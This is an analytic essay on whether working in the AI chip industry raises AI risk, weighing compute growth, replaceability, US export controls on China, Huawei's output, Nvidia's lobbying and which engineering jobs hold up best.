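Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much the pace of AI progress depends on compute. They measured progress by the time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete half the time. Time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates until 2025. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecast, in which growth slows after about 2028, they project that AI able to complete a month-long task half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

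The model assumes that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. If AI systems could improve algorithms quickly on existing chips, slower chip production would delay progress much less. The evidence is also thin, since Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory on only two families of models. The exact years are therefore doubtful, but developers would probably not spend so much on chips if compute made little difference.

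More chips could also make a later pause harder to maintain. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rival countries that agree to stop improving their best AI systems. Their stocks of chips keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster. At first the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with the stronger one, but two years later it would need less than six. The other side has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring, and eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

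In Gan's main example, the agreement can last about 19 months if compute doubles every six months, but only 11 if it doubles every three. These numbers rest on invented payoffs, but faster chip production plausibly shortens the time governments have to catch a cheat.

### One engineer among 2,000

The first reply to this objection is that one worker adds very little. Suppose 2,000 engineers together raise the world's yearly output of AI chips by 5%. Each engineer then adds 0.0025% on average. If one of them had turned the job down and a replacement had done it 90% as well, output would have been lower by only a tenth of that, or 0.00025%.

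This effect may be easier to understand in terms of time. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If frontier developers got 5% more compute on top of that growth, they would reach any given level of compute about 13 days sooner (365 × ln 1.05 ÷ ln 4). The average engineer accounts for about nine minutes of that, and an engineer with a good replacement accounts for just under one minute.

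One engineer's effect is a tiny share of the total, but even a minute can matter if it affects everybody. If delaying AI by a year would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by one percentage point, a minute's delay would reduce it by about 2 in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is about 150 expected deaths avoided. But if getting AI a year earlier would save a million lives through better medicine, getting it a minute earlier would save about two. Nobody knows either starting figure, and someone who thinks delay is useless would replace the 150 with zero.

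### Would someone else do the job?

The 90% in the example is a guess and could easily be too high. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) withdrew the organisation's earlier suggestion that people could largely ignore what they did in a job because someone else would have done it. An employer may fail to fill the post, its first choice is probably better than its second, and the second choice may do similar work elsewhere.

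SEMI's *National Network for Microelectronics Education Announces Inaugural Industry Advisory Committee* cites a McKinsey estimate that the American chip industry could be short of 127,000 to 157,000 workers by 2030. SEMI is a trade association with an interest in attracting recruits, but if the estimate is even roughly right, many jobs will stay unfilled. If there is a 30% chance that nobody else fills a job and a 70% chance that a replacement does it 90% as well, taking it makes a difference of 37% of the average share (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.1), nearly four times the earlier figure.

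80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many jobs come into being when one more person joins a profession. In a simple competitive market, the answer is:

extra jobs = demand elasticity ÷ (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

Demand elasticity measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages, and supply elasticity measures how strongly workers' willingness to take the jobs responds to wages. If the two are equal, one newcomer adds half a job. If workers can easily move to other industries, as many programmers can, a newcomer adds less. For a very specialised job, the market model no longer applies, and a newcomer may add close to one job.

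This reply also faces a moral objection, since many people think it is wrong to do harm even if someone else would do it anyway. The objection counts strongly against a job such as helping a smuggler, but less against improving chip yields, because most chips are used for harmless work and any harm depends on many other people's decisions.

### The same discount for safety work

People who excuse taking a production job because someone else would fill it anyway have to apply the same reasoning to safety jobs. If a chipmaker has 20 firmware security engineers and a replacement would do 90% as well, taking one of those jobs adds only 0.5% to the team's work. That may still be worth more than a much smaller share of chip production, but it is far less than most people would expect from the job title.

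The discount for being replaceable is much smaller for a scarce specialist. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than hire someone below their standard, so a specialist who takes the job adds almost one full worker. Chaver's estimates suggest that the equivalent of only about 7 to 20 full-time people work on verifying data centres or preventing misuse through hardware, so one more would increase that workforce by between 5% and 14%.

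People with ordinary skills can also make a difference, even if they are easy to replace, by deciding differently from the likely replacement. A compliance officer who blocks a suspicious order matters a great deal if the next candidate would have approved it. But scarce skills increase the harm a person can do as well as the benefit. The former ASML engineers who helped build China's EUV prototype had few possible replacements, so they can't say their work made little difference.

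### Learning in industry first

The third reply is that verification needs people who have worked on real chips. This is true of chip security but is a weaker defence of other jobs. A yield engineer, for example, learns how a fab might hide its output, but she may not want to leave a well-paid job by the time an inspectorate exists to hire her.

If 100 engineers take production jobs intending to move into verification later and ten do so, the work of those ten has to justify the careers of all 100. 80,000 Hours values industry jobs mainly for the skills and contacts they provide. A firmware or hardware-testing job teaches more of the skills needed for verification than a production job does, and adds less to chip output. People who choose production as preparation should therefore have a particular later job in mind and a date by which they will start looking for it.

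### Does denying chips to China slow it down?

Export-compliance work differs because it aims to slow one country rather than everyone. Its American supporters talk mostly about military use. According to the transcript Hendrix published, Elizabeth Warren said at the Senate hearing in December 2026 that she had not met a single American who wanted to let China's armed forces use American AI technology against the United States.

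Export controls can't do much about military systems that need few chips, since the Chinese army could use Huawei's chips. They matter more for systems built on a frontier model, which takes very many chips to train, and for operations that run thousands of copies of a model at once, such as large cyberattacks.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is an unusually direct test of whether controls slow Chinese developers. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provided nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If China lost all of both, it would have about 56% of its compute left. Returning to its earlier level would take about five months if the remaining compute grew fourfold each year, or ten months if it doubled each year.

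The actual loss should be smaller because the largest Chinese companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may be able to lease compute in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. Smaller developers are more exposed. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.ai's next large model could be delayed until 2027.

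American companies have also become better at blocking distillation, in which Chinese developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. One of Reuters' sources blamed this for part of Z.ai's delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that blocking distillation would have the quicker effect, while limits on remote compute would do more to hold back the large training runs behind flagship models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that China's lag could grow from three to six months to as much as nine. This is a forecast, since the rule took effect only in November, but the evidence so far supports the claim that controls slow China in the short term.

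### What Huawei's output shows

Critics say export controls help China in the long term by creating a market for its own chips. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, makes this argument in Townhall. He voted in 1998 for strict export rules on satellites, which encouraged foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. Congress took nearly 15 years to reform the rules. He argues that the same thing is happening with chips, citing Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China, which rose from more than 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to 572,000 in the first half of 2026.

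The figures come from the market researcher IDC, and The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports the rest. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% to 678,000, a loss of about 530,000 chips. Huawei's shipments rose by at most 272,000, which replaced about half of that loss. Other Chinese companies replaced most of the rest, and total shipments rose by roughly 5%, to about 2 million.

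These totals count chips rather than computing power. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admits that each Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's best, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Since weaker chips are replacing some of Nvidia's, a 5% rise in the number of chips may mean little or no growth in the computing power China buys each year. Some of Huawei's chips may also contain dies that TSMC made before the Sophgo order came to light, and those chips would be poor evidence of self-sufficiency.

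Estimates of market share differ widely. IDC estimates Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 34% for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports TrendForce's forecast that Chinese companies will take nearly 90% of the high-end market over the whole year. IDC and TrendForce may be counting different chips, so neither share shows how much computing power China has.

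Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. It planned to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips, but demand was likely to exceed that. Memory also limits production. CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, Hindustan Times reports. Tiahrt also writes that China is flooding the market with its chips, but Xu says Huawei has no plans for large exports because it can't meet demand at home.

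American export controls are only one cause of Huawei's growth. China has told its companies to seek approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and it has in effect blocked the H200. It would probably have promoted Huawei anyway, though perhaps with less money and fewer willing customers. The controls seem to have left China with fewer good chips now and a stronger incentive to make its own. That incentive may outweigh the shortage in the 2030s, but the shortage matters more if the most dangerous period comes before then.

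The Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. It also reports that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If that model performs nearly as well as the best American models, the critics will have much better evidence than shipment figures.

### What a longer lead is for

Even if controls slow China, they reduce AI risk only if somebody uses the extra time well. Gan models the slowdown and the use of the extra time separately. In one scenario, the leading country pauses for 12 months while its rival keeps racing. Gan compares two policies in this scenario. One halves the growth of the rival's research capacity, as chip controls might. The other halves the rate at which the leader's methods spread to the rival, as better security might. The table gives the chance of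 a global catastrophe.

| Policy | Leader pauses for 12 months | Leader pauses for its whole lead |
|---|---|---|
| No new policy | 29% | 29% |
| Rival's research capacity grows half as fast | 28% | 24% |
| Leader's methods spread half as fast | 25% | 18% |

In the model, slowing the rival's growth lowers the risk by only about one percentage point unless the leader also pauses for longer. The risk is 80% if neither country pauses. These percentages come from a pessimistic scenario and are not forecasts. Halving one of the two quantities compared may also be much harder than halving the other. Still, the comparison shows that supporters of controls have to assume their own side will pause for longer if controls are to reduce the risk by much.

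American politicians disagree about this. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, told the December hearing that "losing this race is not an option", which suggests he wants a lead so that America can win. Warren wants to restrict both AI development in America and chip sales to China. Her position fits the safety argument better, because export controls alone don't require American developers to slow down.

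Critics also warn that controls increase tension and concentrate power. China's commerce ministry has condemned the November rule as an abuse of export controls, but such statements are poor evidence of how much a rule raises the risk of conflict. The concern about concentrated power has more support, since a few American companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

Both concerns affect whether rivals could reach an agreement. In Gan's model, a rival with as much compute as the leader could catch up so quickly that a pause would not hold at the normal cost of monitoring. But if the leader would end up with 55% of the control after a race rather than 50%, the weaker country has more reason to cheat, and the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier by keeping the rival behind, or harder by giving the rival less to gain.

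### The view from China, Taiwan and the Netherlands

A Chinese engineer at SMIC may see American control of AI as the greater danger, and Chinese-made chips as protection against a foreign government that can cut off supplies. Her work also adds to the world's compute and shortens any American lead. Because experienced chip engineers are scarce in China, she may make more difference than someone in the same job at TSMC. If she wants to reduce AI risk without taking a side, she could work on the security of Huawei's chips. Any agreement between China and the United States would need Chinese engineers who could check American hardware and make Chinese hardware easier to check.

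An engineer at TSMC in Taiwan contributes more directly to the growth of frontier AI, because the company makes most of the leading chips. Many Taiwanese also think the chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend the island, so they may value its success for reasons unrelated to AI. They would also be among the first to suffer if competition over chips led to war, so they have to weigh the harm of greater tension against any supposed benefit of an American lead.

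A Dutch engineer at ASML can support her government's ban on selling EUV machines to China and still object to rules made in Washington. Hindustan Times reported that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven," the town where ASML has its headquarters. Wider limits on sales and servicing would also affect products that have little to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, many of them for cars and household electronics. An ASML engineer who wants to know whether her own work adds to AI risk can ask which customers' fabs it helps and what those fabs make.

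### Nvidia's change of tone

The reasons employers give their staff and the public for selling chips usually suit the company. Nvidia is the clearest example. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, told reporters in December 2025 that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He also said that restrictions had not slowed China, and that Nvidia needed to offer competitive chips there because Chinese customers would refuse weaker ones.

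Nvidia was then lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on AI chips. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. Eastland reported that Huang said he did not recall calling the bill "detrimental" to the United States, although he had called it that to reporters a year earlier. Banks's figures are an opponent's account, but nobody disputes that Nvidia opposed a bill that would have required much of what Huang said he wanted.

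At the same hearing, Huang said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", according to KIOS. He promised that Nvidia would "comply fully" with whatever policy the government chose (Global Times, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy*, 2026). Nvidia's board has created a committee to oversee national security and export controls, and the company has stopped shipping the H200 to China.

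Nvidia had strong commercial reasons to change its tone. Its shares had lost more than a quarter of their value in a month, over $1.3 trillion, according to WHDH's *Senators batter Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in bipartisan hearing*. It was no longer counting on revenue from China, so promising to obey stricter rules put less of its expected revenue at risk than it would have a year earlier. In November, The Information reported that Nvidia was one of the strongest opponents of limits on renting chips abroad, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. The new posts and the end of H200 shipments are real changes, but it is too early to tell whether Nvidia's lobbying has changed as much as its language.

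Nvidia's opponents have commercial interests too. American AI developers benefit when Chinese competitors lose compute, and American cloud companies would have gained from first claim on Nvidia's chips. An engineer should treat both Nvidia and its opponents as interested parties and look for independent evidence.

### What an employee can influence

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, stopped sales to Megaspeed without needing the support of Huang, the chief executive. Huang testified that he had learned the details of that decision only in the week of the hearing, Engadget reported. But after the decision, Huang still told the public that Nvidia had found no diversion. After hearing Teter's testimony, Representative Brian Mast said Nvidia had probably had the controls of a company that made video game chips.

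Most engineers have much less power than a general counsel. A junior engineer can decide how carefully to test a security check, what to record, and whether to report a problem. She can refuse to sign a statement she believes is false. But she has little chance of changing what the company tells Congress.

Engineers can also build tools that managers may want later. Nvidia could quickly make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers during the political crisis of November 2026 because the software already existed. The engineers who wrote it gave Nvidia a working tool to offer instead of a promise, though they did not cause the crisis or the policy.

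Before accepting a security or compliance job, an applicant can ask who can stop a shipment, whom that person reports to, and when the company last turned down a large order. If the interviewer can't name one, the team may have little influence.

### Which jobs hold up best?

Someone who can't settle these disputes can look for work that would still help even if her opinion is wrong. The table compares six kinds of job under three assumptions. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

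| Job | If faster compute growth is dangerous | If denying chips to China raises risk | If states never agree to limit AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, memory or packaging engineer | Adds to risk | Little change | Little change |
| Equipment or service engineer | Adds to risk at fabs that make AI chips | Depends on the customer | Depends on the customer |
| Export-compliance engineer | May help by slowing one side | Adds to risk | Useful only if controls help |
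| Security engineer protecting model weights | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Verification engineer | Helps if it makes a slowdown possible | Helps by offering another way to manage rivalry | Loses much of its value |
| Supply-chain analyst | Helps governments see the pace | Helps show whether controls work | Still useful for forecasting |

The safety case is strongest for jobs that protect model weights. Both supporters and opponents of chip controls have reason to prevent theft, and the work doesn't depend on a treaty. Its main weakness is that it also protects a careless developer's advantage. Better security might also help Nvidia sell more chips, but as long as memory and packaging limit supply, it mostly changes which customers get them.

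Verification work could do more good but depends more on politics. In Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from about 19 months to 32, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. Verification devices could also help a government abuse its power. Supply-chain analysis carries less risk of harm, though much of the paid work serves investors who want to build more data centres.

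Export compliance is a good choice for someone who has considered the arguments about China and thinks export controls reduce risk. Someone who thinks the controls provoke a race should avoid most of this work, though stopping sales to criminals would still be worthwhile. Tracking software is part of both compliance and verification, because governments could use the same records to enforce controls now and check an agreement later.

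Production work is the hardest to defend as a way of reducing AI risk. An engineer might still choose it because she needs the income, enjoys the work, or thinks faster AI will do more good than harm. But if a memory plant and a firmware security team offer a graduate jobs that suit her equally well, she can prefer the security team without settling the argument about China.
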